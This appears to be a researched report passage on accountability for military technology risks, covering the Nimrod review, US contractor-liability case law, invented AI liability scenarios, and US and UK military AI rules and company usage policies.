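He found that BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and had given the ministry the impression that the work was complete. In the company's defence, it had not flown or maintained the fleet day to day, and the dangerous features had been in the aircraft for many years, with the ministry's knowledge. The RAF's own experience of fuel leaks was at least as relevant as the manufacturer's drawings. But the ministry was paying BAE Systems to find such hazards, and it could not easily decide what to do about the open ones if it thought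 the work was finished.

In his view, QinetiQ had failed to act as an independent check and had supported the work without reading the reports properly. The company could argue that its role was only advisory, that it had not written the analysis, and that it had no power to ground an aircraft. These points limit its responsibility for the accident but do little to excuse its approval. A careless approval was probably worse than none, because the ministry could reasonably take it as a sign that an independent adviser had checked the manufacturer's work.

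The project team had delegated much of the task to someone too junior and had not supervised it closely enough. Haddon-Cave also blamed the wider ministry, where years of reorganisation and financial targets had distracted people from airworthiness. In the team's defence, it had hired the company that knew the design best and another to check the work, while supporting an ageing fleet in two wars and under orders to save money. But only the ministry could decide whether the aircraft flew. It could pay others for analysis, but it still had to understand enough of the result to know what risk it was accepting.

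As at SL-1, each organisation could say that another was supposed to be checking. The Nimrod's formal arrangements were better, with a designated adviser and a formal document for somebody to accept. They failed because the manufacturer, the adviser and the project team all relied on one another's work, so three apparently separate checks amounted to little more than one.

#### Duty holders and a separate regulator

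Britain responded by making named commanders responsible for flying risks and creating a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which began work in April 2010. The Authority sets the rules for military flying and audits the organisations that must follow them. It is separate from the commanders who operate the aircraft and the teams that buy and support them. It later became part of the Defence Safety Authority, which covers the armed forces more widely.

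The named commanders are called duty holders and have three levels. A delivery duty holder is typically the commander of an air station, an operating duty holder is a much more senior commander, and the head of the service is at the top. Each is personally accountable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until further precautions would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A duty holder who can't do this must refer the risk upwards or stop the flying.

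In the United States, an acquisition official accepts the risk of a system, and a representative of the users must agree if the risk is serious or high. In Britain, the officer who accepts the risk also commands the people exposed to it. This officer sees the aircraft every day and can cancel the next day's flight, while a procurement official in a distant office may be slower to act.

However, a commander is also under pressure to complete the mission, as the battalion commanders at Desert Rock were. Personal accountability gives the commander a reason to resist that pressure, and so does the separate regulator. But the regulator still belongs to the ministry whose aircraft it regulates, and a station commander is rarely an expert on fuel pipes. A duty holder for XV230 would have needed the manufacturer and the project team to explain, in terms a pilot could act on, that refuelling in flight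 could bring fuel into contact with a hot pipe.

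## Who can be sued when military technology injures people

The official who accepts a risk does not pay for the injuries that follow, and the US armed forces seldom pay damages either. An injured service member can claim disability benefits but cannot sue the government for negligence connected with military service. The service member may still be able to sue a federal contractor (Wright 2026, *When You Are Injured on Active Duty*). Whether the suit succeeds depends largely on who chose the dangerous feature and who knew about the danger.

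### Why soldiers sue the supplier

Until 1946, people injured by federal employees often had to ask Congress to pass a private bill to compensate them. That year, Congress passed the Federal Tort Claims Act, which let people sue the government for torts, or wrongful injuries for which a court can award damages. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court had to decide whether soldiers could use the Act when other members of the forces had negligently injured them.

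In Feres v. United States, the Supreme Court considered three claims against the government together. Feres had died in a fire at Pine Camp, New York, where the Army had allegedly housed him in barracks with a defective heating plant and no adequate fire watch. An Army surgeon had left a 30-inch towel marked "Medical Department U. S. Army" inside Jefferson during an abdominal operation. Griggs had died after allegedly careless treatment by Army surgeons. The Court rejected all three claims and held that the government is not liable for injuries to service members that arise from activity "incident to service".

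The wording of the Act gave the soldiers a good argument. It covered negligence by members of the armed forces as well as other government employees, and it excluded claims from combat in wartime, which suggested that Congress meant to allow claims from peacetime. Of the 18 bills on the subject introduced in Congress between 1925 and 1935, 16 expressly excluded service members, but the bill that Congress finally passed had no such exclusion. The Supreme Court admitted that no reading was "above challenge" and that Congress could easily correct a mistake.

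The Supreme Court sided with the government for three reasons. No American law had ever let a soldier sue his superiors or the government for negligence. The Federal Tort Claims Act also applied the law of the place where the injury happened, which made little sense for soldiers, who do not choose where they serve. And Congress had already set up a compensation system for them. Griggs's widow stood to receive more than $22,000 in benefits, while Illinois law would have allowed her damages of at most $15,000.

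That comparison works best when the cause of death is obvious. It would have meant little to the veterans of the atomic tests, whose benefit claims the Veterans Administration rejected for years. Benefits also don't depend on whose mistake caused the injury, so an injured soldier can receive them without a trial, but the Army also avoids having to defend its conduct in court.

*Feres* protects only the government, so a soldier can still sue the company that made the equipment, usually under state tort law. By the 1980s many soldiers were doing so. The Los Angeles Times' *Liability Issue* quoted a lawyer who called the extent of the companies' liability "a billion-dollar question".

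### The helicopter hatch

On April 27, 1983, a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. Three crewmen got out through open windows at the back. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned. His escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water, and other equipment obstructed the handle.

Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, over the hatch and over an allegedly faulty repair to the flight controls. A jury awarded him $725,000 without specifying which claim it had accepted, but an appeals court rejected both claims. He appealed over the hatch, and in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) the Supreme Court set out the contractor defence, which can shield a supplier from injury claims over what the government ordered it to do.

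The appeals court had based this defence on *Feres*. It reasoned that if soldiers could sue the manufacturer, the manufacturer would raise its prices, and the government would end up paying for injuries that soldiers could not sue it over. The Supreme Court rejected that basis as both too broad and too narrow. A company selling the military a standard product would escape every soldier's claim, even if no official had considered the design. But a civilian could still sue the maker of a fighter aircraft over the noise of engines that the government had deliberately chosen.

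The Court relied instead on a part of the Tort Claims Act that bars suits over officials' discretionary decisions. Choosing a design for military equipment can mean trading safety for combat effectiveness, and Congress did not want juries to second-guess such choices in suits against the government. The Court thought that suits against the manufacturer would let them do so indirectly. It held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

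1. federal officials approved a reasonably precise specification for it;
2. the supplier built it to that specification; and
3. the supplier told the government about any danger in its use that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The requirement to warn removes an incentive to hide hazards. Without it, a company could lose the contract by reporting a hazard but would owe no damages if it kept quiet.

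The Court also gave examples of products outside the defence. If a procurement officer orders standard helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outward, the government has no significant interest in that feature. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still add any safety feature state law requires. In Boyle's case, the specifications showed the hatch that his father said was defective, so Sikorsky could not have met both the contract and the safety duty his father wanted the court to impose.

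Four justices dissented. William Brennan wrote that the approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had never noticed the defect. He pointed out that the defence covers even a blatant, easily corrected fault if the contractor missed it. This is a serious weakness, because a supplier has to disclose only what it knows, so a company that tests thoroughly has more to report than one that hardly tests. Brennan also objected that contractors had lobbied Congress for such protection and failed to get it.

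The majority feared that a stricter rule would discourage contractors from helping with designs, because they would be liable for any flaw they overlooked. That concern is reasonable for complex equipment, where the government needs the manufacturer's advice, but it doesn't explain why a dead copilot's family should bear the loss. The Court did not finally decide the family's claim and sent the case back, because it could not tell whether the appeals court had left the facts to the jury, as it should have.

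A supplier that wants the defence has to prove each condition, often decades later. The hazard log that the Pentagon's system-safety standard requires could be important evidence, because it records what the contractor reported and what the government accepted.

### Agent Orange

From 1961 to 1971, American and South Vietnamese forces sprayed herbicides to remove the enemy's cover and destroy crops. The best known was Agent Orange, a roughly equal mixture of two weedkillers. One of them, 2,4,5-T, contained traces of dioxin, a toxic byproduct of its manufacture that veterans later blamed for cancers and other illnesses.

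Veterans began suing Dow Chemical and other manufacturers in the late 1970s. On the eve of trial in 1984, the companies settled for $180 million, which a federal appeals court called "nuisance value" because the claims faced such difficulties. According to the Second Circuit's *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (2008), the fund eventually grew to about $330 million, mostly paid between 1987 and 1997 to some 291,000 people. That is at most about $1,130 each on average:

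$330 million ÷ 291,000 ≈ $1,134

The plaintiffs in 287 cases refused the settlement and lost. The trial court found that none of them could prove that Agent Orange had caused a particular illness, or which company had made the herbicide involved. It also held that the contractor defence barred their claims.

The 2008 ruling dealt with 16 later cases, in which veterans or their families had discovered the illness after the deadline for claiming from the fund. Their best argument was based on the Army's specifications, which covered the ingredients and their purity but not dioxin or the manufacturing process. A German company, Boehringer, had a slower, lower-temperature process that the veterans said left little or no dioxin, and Dow adopted a similar one while the Army was still buying. The Second Circuit accepted that a jury might find that the companies could have met their contracts and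 also made a safer herbicide, which would make Agent Orange much like the air conditioner.

The companies won this point because the government kept ordering Agent Orange after the Army reviewed the toxicity of a closely related herbicide, Agent Purple, in April 1963. Officials at the review meeting, held at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, concluded that the spraying posed no health hazard to people or domestic animals. An earlier case before the same appeals court concerned a cable that connected a parachute to the crew module of an Air Force jet. The Air Force had learned that the cable could corrode if its coating was damaged, and had reordered it anyway. The court held that reordering a product with knowledge of its defect counts as approving the design, and it applied this rule to Agent Orange.

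The two cases differ in what officials knew about the danger. The Air Force knew that its cable corroded and thought better maintenance would deal with it. The officials at Edgewood thought the herbicide was harmless in the way the forces were using it, so they did not knowingly accept a risk of cancer for a military advantage. The ruling protects a decision that officials made after a proper review, even if the evidence they reviewed was poor.

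The veterans also argued that the manufacturers had hidden what they knew. Company documents recorded concern about liver damage and chloracne, a severe skin disease, among factory workers. Some dated from 1965, two years after the Edgewood meeting. The Second Circuit doubted that the companies could prove, without a trial, that they had shared everything they knew. It ruled for them anyway because it found no evidence that they had known of a danger to troops that might have changed the military's decision. In particular, it found no evidence that they had known dioxin might cause cancer.

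Under this reading, a supplier must disclose only dangers "substantial enough to influence the military decision". The court reasoned that a list of every conceivable hazard would make the important ones harder to notice. That reasoning is sensible, but the rule also lets a supplier decide in advance what an officer would consider important. An officer who knew more about the sick factory workers might have examined the herbicide more closely.

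### An earplug the Army did not design

The manufacturers of Agent Orange could show that the Army had ordered something not sold commercially, because it wanted 2,4,5-T that was more than 90 per cent pure and the commercial version was never more than 55 per cent pure. Aearo, which began selling the Combat Arms earplug to the Army in the late 1990s, could show nothing comparable. The manufacturer 3M bought Aearo in 2008 and later faced thousands of lawsuits. According to Seeger Weiss, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, the suits alleged that the companies had knowingly sold a faulty product between 2003 and 2013 and damaged the hearing of more than 800,000 veterans.

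3M argued that it had designed the earplug in close collaboration with the military. In July 2020, in the Northern District of Florida's *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation*, Judge Casey Rodgers ruled that 3M could not use the contractor defence because too little evidence supported it. The Star Tribune's *Judge rules against key 3M defense in earplug lawsuit* quotes her finding that the design "came into existence without any input from the Army". The Army had never asked for design proposals or settled the details through competitive bidding.

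The Army bought these earplugs in very large numbers, but that did not mean it had chosen their design. The herbicide companies, by contrast, had minutes and memos in which officials argued over purity, testing and toxicity. These records helped the companies even though they had proposed some of the specifications themselves, because a court considers whether officials genuinely reviewed a design, regardless of who first drew it up.

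### Protection from Congress

Judges created the contractor defence, and a supplier may wait years to learn whether it applies. Congress can give more certain protection in advance. In a law on atomic weapons testing, 50 U.S.C. 2783(b), it redirected lawsuits from the contractors that carried out the tests to the government. A civilian therefore sues the government instead of the contractor. A veteran is worse off, because a claim against the government for an injury in service should fail under *Feres*. The law protects contractors whether or not they followed their instructions or warned anyone.

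An indemnity for unusually hazardous work, such as the Army could give its microreactor companies under Public Law 85-804, works differently. The injured person can still sue the supplier and win, but the government pays. The main arrangements have very different results for an injured soldier:

| Arrangement | Can the soldier win damages from the supplier? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| No special protection | Yes, by proving a defect or negligence | The supplier, which may then raise its prices |
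| Contractor defence | No | The soldier, apart from benefits |
| Atomic-test law | No | The soldier, apart from benefits |
| Indemnity | Yes, by proving a defect or negligence | The government, within the terms of its promise |

Indemnity is much better for injured people than the other two forms of protection. It costs the government more, which is one reason an official might hesitate to grant it, but that money pays for injuries the work causes. Under the other two forms, those injuries still have a cost, but it does not appear in any budget for the equipment.

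### The bombing at Bagram

The most recent ruling concerns a contractor's supervision of its workers. In November 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, walked towards a five-kilometre race at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb detonated a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries that left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a much worse attack.

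Nayeb worked on the base, in a vehicle yard that the contractor Fluor ran for the Army. The military required its contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, to help the economy and stabilise the Afghan government. The military had screened Nayeb, learned that he had once been involved with the Taliban, and approved him. But Fluor had to supervise him, and the base's rules required Fluor to escort workers like him whenever they left their work site.

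Army investigators found Fluor primarily responsible. Its supervisors did not clearly understand who was in charge of Nayeb. Fluor had not fired him even though he had slept on the job and disappeared from his work area. He had also borrowed tools he did not need for his job and used them to build the bomb on the base. On the day of the attack, Fluor relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee instead of escorting Nayeb to the gate, and Nayeb went undetected for nearly an hour.

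Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the case under a doctrine called battlefield preemption, which barred such claims in wartime when a contractor was taking part in combat activities under military command. The doctrine applied even if the contractor had disobeyed the military's instructions.

#### What the majority decided

The Supreme Court rejected that doctrine by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on April 22, 2026. Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing the lawsuit challenges. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans but, according to Hencely, had not required it to leave Nayeb unsupervised or lend him tools. The Army had also found that Fluor broke its instructions. A contractor could therefore obey both the Army and South Carolina's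 negligence law. The majority compared Fluor's contract to the one for the air conditioner.

Fluor and the government also argued that the Constitution bars such suits because it gives war powers to Congress and the President, not the states. The majority replied with old cases in which people had won damages for wartime acts, including an 1804 case against a Navy captain who had seized a Danish ship. It also noted that Congress can shield contractors when it wants to, as it did in the atomic-test law. In 2008 the Defense Department had warned contractors not to expect the government's immunity to cover their own actions.

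The Court assumed for the purpose of the ruling that the military had not authorised Fluor's conduct, and sent the case back to the appeals court. It did not find Fluor liable, and Hencely still has to prove his claim.

#### The dissent on war powers

Samuel Alito, joined by John Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, argued that no state law should interfere with military operations in a war zone. Hiring former Taliban members was dangerous, and commanders had chosen to accept the danger for strategic reasons. Alito expected Fluor to blame the Army for clearing Nayeb. Lawyers would then question officers and demand secret documents, and a jury would have to judge the commanders' choice. The court might also have to apply Afghan law, because the injury happened in Afghanistan.

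He also pointed out that if South Carolina law applied and both the Army and Fluor were at fault, Fluor could owe the full compensation, since Hencely cannot sue the Army. A contractor might therefore have to pay for the military's mistakes as well as its own. This is unfair, but the unfairness comes from the government's immunity and would remain if injured soldiers lost their claims against contractors too.

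Alito is probably right that the trial will touch on military decisions, but it is less clear that this is a reason to stop it at the beginning. The appeals court had concluded that Hencely's claims did not require it to judge whether the military had acted reasonably, and a court can still reject a claim that is in substance a challenge to a commander's choice. Alito's approach would completely avoid the risk of a court judging military decisions, but a contractor that ignored a clear Army rule would not be liable under state law.

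The VFW (2026), a veterans' organisation, welcomed the decision as a victory for service members. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to reconsider their risks and prices. The military may therefore pay more for services on bases, but part of the increase would go towards better supervision. The Army had already contracted for such supervision at Bagram but did not receive it.

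Congress could still change the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) describes several options. Congress could leave the courts to develop the law, or pass a broad shield for combat-related work, perhaps modelled on the one for atomic testing. It could instead protect only contractors that were following specific government commands, or prevent contractors from using the government's combat immunity at all. Protecting only contractors that followed specific commands would fit the reasoning behind *Boyle* best, because it would protect the government's decisions without protecting a contractor that disobeyed them.

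### Three invented cases about AI models

A company that supplies an AI model may be both selling a product and performing a service, because its engineers can run the model on the company's computers and keep changing it after delivery. *Boyle* deals with the design of equipment and *Hencely* with a contractor's conduct, so one lawsuit could involve both. The examples below are invented, and the answers are inferences from rulings on helicopters, herbicides, earplugs and base security.

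#### The Army buys a commercial model unchanged

An Army helicopter unit subscribes to the same model that the company sells to the public. A mechanic asks how tightly to fasten a rotor bolt, and the model gives the wrong figure. The bolt fails in flight, and the injured pilot sues the company.

Under settled law, the contractor defence does not cover a standard product whose dangerous feature no official chose. It is a fairly safe inference that the same rule applies to an AI model. The company would be in the same position as if a civilian airline had sued it. The pilot would still have to prove that the model was defective or the company careless, and the company would argue that the mechanic should have used the maintenance manual. The rulings on contractors do not address whether state law would treat a model's answer as a product, a service or something else.

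The result might change when the Army renews the subscription. If the Army tested the model, found that 2 per cent of its maintenance figures were wrong, and renewed anyway with an order to check every figure, the company could compare the model to the corroding parachute cable. That argument would be strongest in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, because courts elsewhere do not have to follow its rule on reordering.

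#### The government orders the company to remove a limit

Another company trains a model for air-defence crews. The model will not recommend firing until two sensors identify an aircraft as hostile. The Army wants faster advice and orders the company in writing to remove this limit. The company does so and reports that wrong recommendations rose in tests from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A general approves the new version, and a crew that follows its advice shoots down a friendly helicopter.

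This case is close to *Boyle*, because the families would be asking a jury to hold the company liable for omitting a safeguard that the Army had told it to omit. The company should win if the Army approved that precise change, the delivered model matched it, and the company passed on the test results. Those conditions are settled law, but how they apply to a model's training is still unsettled.

The company might find it hardest to prove that the model conformed to the order. Anyone can check whether a hatch opens outward, but retraining a model to drop one limit can change its behaviour in other ways. If the retrained model also began misreading a sensor, the Army would not have ordered that fault, and the company's position would be more like Fluor's.

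The wording of the order also matters. If the Army asked only for advice within five seconds and left the method to the company, the order would resemble a specification of cooling capacity. A contract allowing the government to use the model for any lawful purpose would probably not be enough either, because it permits uses without approving a particular design.

If the helicopter had been carrying foreign civilians in another country, their families could not sue the American government under the Tort Claims Act, which excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. They might sue the company, but it could raise the same defence against them as against soldiers. It is uncertain which country's law would apply.

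#### The company does not disclose a known defect

A third company supplies a model that summarises intelligence reports. The company's testers discover that the model leaves warnings about friendly troops out of its summaries of 3 in every 100 long reports. The company does not tell the Army, which has approved detailed specifications for the model. An officer relies on one of these summaries and orders a strike on a building where American soldiers are sheltering.

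The company would probably lose the contractor defence, even if the model met every specification. The duty to warn about known dangers is settled, but it is unclear how serious a danger must be to require a warning. An error rate of 3 per cent would clearly matter to an officer choosing targets, but might not matter to a unit that summarises reports on spare parts. If the Army had kept its use of the model secret, the company could argue that it knew of no danger in that use. The Agent Orange ruling gives this argument some support, because the court asked what the manufacturers knew about the danger to troops in the field, not to workers in the factory.

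It is also unclear what would count as a warning. A company that tests a model heavily may find thousands of errors. If it mentions the missing warnings on page 1,400 of a technical report, it has literally disclosed them, but it has also hidden an important danger among trivial ones, which is what the Second Circuit worried about.

A company that never tested long reports would be in a stronger legal position, since it would have no known defect to disclose. The Army can partly correct this by requiring in the contract that the company run the tests and report the results. A company that then skipped the tests would have broken its instructions, as Fluor allegedly did, and could not easily argue that the government had approved the result.

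## Military rules on autonomous weapons and AI companies' usage policies, 2012 to 2025

By 2025 both the Pentagon and AI companies had written rules on how armed forces could use AI. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons dates from 2012 and applies to its own officials and commanders. The companies' usage policies, either published or written into contracts, list what customers may and may not do with a model. The Pentagon wrote its rules with missiles and drones in mind, while the companies wrote theirs mostly for the general public, so the two sets fit together badly.

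### The Pentagon's directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Department of Defense published the revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2023. An official quoted by the department called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. A missile fired at a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself. A missile sent to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target.

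The central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment in advance, by choosing where, when and against what a weapon may act, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within those bounds, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Some officers have read the rule more strictly. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, corrects a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that the policy required a human in every decision to fire.

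The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up this ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint. There is a reasonable case for leaving the word open, since a crew has seconds to act when defending a base against a salvo of missiles but may have hours when hunting a single truck. But without a definition, the reviewing officials decide what the rule means each time they apply it, and outsiders can't check their reasoning. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon.

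#### Who reviews a weapon

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. This is much stricter than the system-safety standard, which allows a project manager alone to accept a medium risk of death.

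At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, limits the time and area of an engagement, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they check that the weapon has performed under realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand it and switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

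Many weapons are exempt from this process, including semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming equipment such as missiles. A new weapon that worked like Patriot in its automatic mode would probably qualify. The exemption makes military sense, because these defensive weapons have to react quickly and their targets are usually missiles. But it relies on an operator to stop a mistaken engagement in time, and Hawley's work on Patriot suggests that people do this badly.

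The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in urgent cases, but the military must still test the weapon and review its legality.

#### Testing and changes to the software

The directive requires testing for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from the senior review. The tests must be realistic, allow for an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. The directive also incorporates the system-safety standard, with its hazard tables and named officials. It requires the services to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without giving a number for what is acceptable.

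After a weapon is fielded, the military service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. If an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms or targets change beyond what the original approval covers, the senior officials must review it again. Someone has to judge when a change is that large, as the AEC's Idaho office had to with SL-1's higher power level. For a weapon that uses a commercial AI model, someone could have to make that judgment every time the company releases a new version.

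#### Commanders, operators and lawyers

Commanders must use a weapon in line with its design, testing, training and approval. They may not modify a semi-autonomous weapon to work autonomously without new approval, unless the new use is exempt. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The services must certify that operators are trained to do this.

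These duties have to restrain commanders when a weapon's design does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already run fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The Army's early rule against using Patriot's automatic mode was a similar restraint, but it did not last.

Lawyers must also review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that a service intends to buy or modify. They check it against domestic and international law, especially the law of war, which forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at military targets or that cause needless suffering. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to carry out such reviews. The United States has not joined that protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy.

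A legal review covers a weapon and its intended uses, but a commander must still judge whether each attack is lawful. To review an AI system, lawyers need to know how often it mistakes a bus for a lorry, which they can learn only from testing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told departments to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Ten days may be enough if the test results are good, since the period starts only when the lawyers have them.

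#### Pressure to revise the directive

The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so the executive branch can rewrite it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, required the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how he would protect American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. A yearly review suits a technology that changes this fast, but officials under orders to speed up AI adoption may see testing mainly as a delay.

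The existing rules may already be hard to carry out. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. The sample was small and included some early-stage projects. But the office that teaches these tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

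### Britain's rules for all military AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, covers weapons as well as software that identifies objects in surveillance images, tools that help commanders plan, and language models that personnel departments use. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools.

Project teams must assess ethical risks, including physical harm, discrimination and unclear accountability. The residual risk determines who must approve the project. One of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally ministers, must approve projects with the gravest risks, while the organisation running the project can approve those with moderate or minor risks. This system resembles the American table for accepting hazards but covers more kinds of harm.

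Every major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its projects have proper checks and clear lines of responsibility. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, all had done so by 2025. Larger or riskier projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent check. When one organisation hands an AI system to another, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk of using it, a kind of duty nobody had when the Pentagon took over responsibility for troop safety at Desert Rock V.

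Under the rules, an AI system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder", and each project must name the people responsible for things such as the training data. This is fairer to an operator who relied on a badly trained model, but it could also bring back the problem that Haddon-Cave found with the Nimrod, where each organisation assumed that another had done the checking.

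#### What Britain asks of suppliers

A supplier must show that it is competent to deliver a product the ministry can rely on for its intended use. If it builds on someone else's software, it must explain why this doesn't undermine confidence in the result. The origin of all training and test data must be documented, along with the data's compliance with the law and the ministry's ethical policy. If the AI comes from abroad, the senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

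These demands suit a company that trains a small model on sonar recordings, but they are much harder to meet for a frontier model, whose developer trained it on vast amounts of material from many sources and may regard the details as a trade secret. The ministry lets a project depart from the rules if it assesses and manages the extra risk, and a covering note describes the rules as "the aiming point or ideal end state". Officials can therefore still obtain a model that doesn't meet the rules, but someone has to record what the ministry doesn't know about it.

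The ministry also tells its teams to check whether foreign export controls would limit its freedom to modify or operate an AI system. It does not tell them to check the supplier's usage policy, which could have the same effect.

### From Project Maven to the 2025 contracts

The best-known early dispute over military use of a company's AI concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon program, begun in 2017, that used machine learning to find objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the technology and said it flagged images for a person to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". In spring 2018, thousands of Google employees argued in a signed letter that the company "should not be in the business of war". In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, which ran into 2019.

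The employees' objection was mainly moral. They did not want to help build the software, and they were not warning the Pentagon that it would fail. A company can act on that kind of objection by declining the work. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers.

A few days after the decision, Google published a set of AI principles. It promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It said it would still work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity and training. Other developers later wrote restrictions of their own, and between January 2024 and February 2025 four leading companies relaxed theirs:

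| Date | Company | Earlier rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Banned use for "military and warfare" | Dropped that phrase but kept a ban on using its services to "develop or use weapons" |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Applied the same policy to government agencies as to other customers | Let selected agencies use its models for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but kept its ban on "the design or use of weapons" |
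| November 2024 | Meta | Banned military use of its Llama models | Allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use them |
| February 2025 | Google | Ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance | Removed the list of forbidden applications and promised human oversight and respect for international law |

Some companies changed their policies more than others. Google replaced a specific promise with a general one, which is much harder to hold it to. Anthropic made a narrow exception and left the main prohibition in place. OpenAI's change was more ambiguous than it looked, because much depends on what it means to "use" a weapon. A model that helps a crew detect a drone, for example, is at most one step away from the weapon that shoots it down. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would work with Anduril, a defence manufacturer, on systems to defend against drones.

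Executives had reasons other than revenue. When Google changed its principles, two executives wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. That argument is stronger than it was in 2018, because AI models have become much more useful to armed forces, including hostile ones. But the companies were also competing for government business, and it is difficult to tell how much each motive mattered.

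On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO 2025). The Pentagon, which had its own rules on weapons, was now buying models from companies that had their own usage policies. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, and a dispute with Anthropic followed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

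### Ranking targets under both sets of rules

Suppose an air force wants a general-purpose model to read intercepted messages, surveillance reports and descriptions of drone images, then rank 40 buildings by how likely each is to contain an enemy command post. An analyst reviews the list and a commander decides what to attack.

The Pentagon's directive applies only if the model is part of a weapon system. If the model only produces a list on an office computer, the air force can argue that it isn't. If the model is part of a weapon system, the directive classifies "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets" as semi-autonomous functions, as long as an operator still chooses what to engage. The weapon would then need testing and a legal review, but neither case would require approval from the three senior officials.

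This is a serious gap. If the analyst has two hours for the list, each building gets three minutes:

120 minutes ÷ 40 buildings = 3 minutes per building

A person still chooses the targets, as the directive requires, but may have time to do little more than confirm the model's ranking. A command post that the model ranked 41st would not appear on the list. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would close the gap in the directive, but it could also bring much ordinary intelligence software under rules meant for missiles.

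Britain's rules cover the ranking tool whether or not it is a weapon. The project would have to assess the risk and find someone senior enough to approve it. The model would need to come with information about its known errors and weaknesses. The analyst should have other sources to compare with the list, and a relevant expert should make further checks if the decision is important or risky. Most of these checks on the tool's advice are recommended, not required, so a commander in a hurry could skip them more easily.

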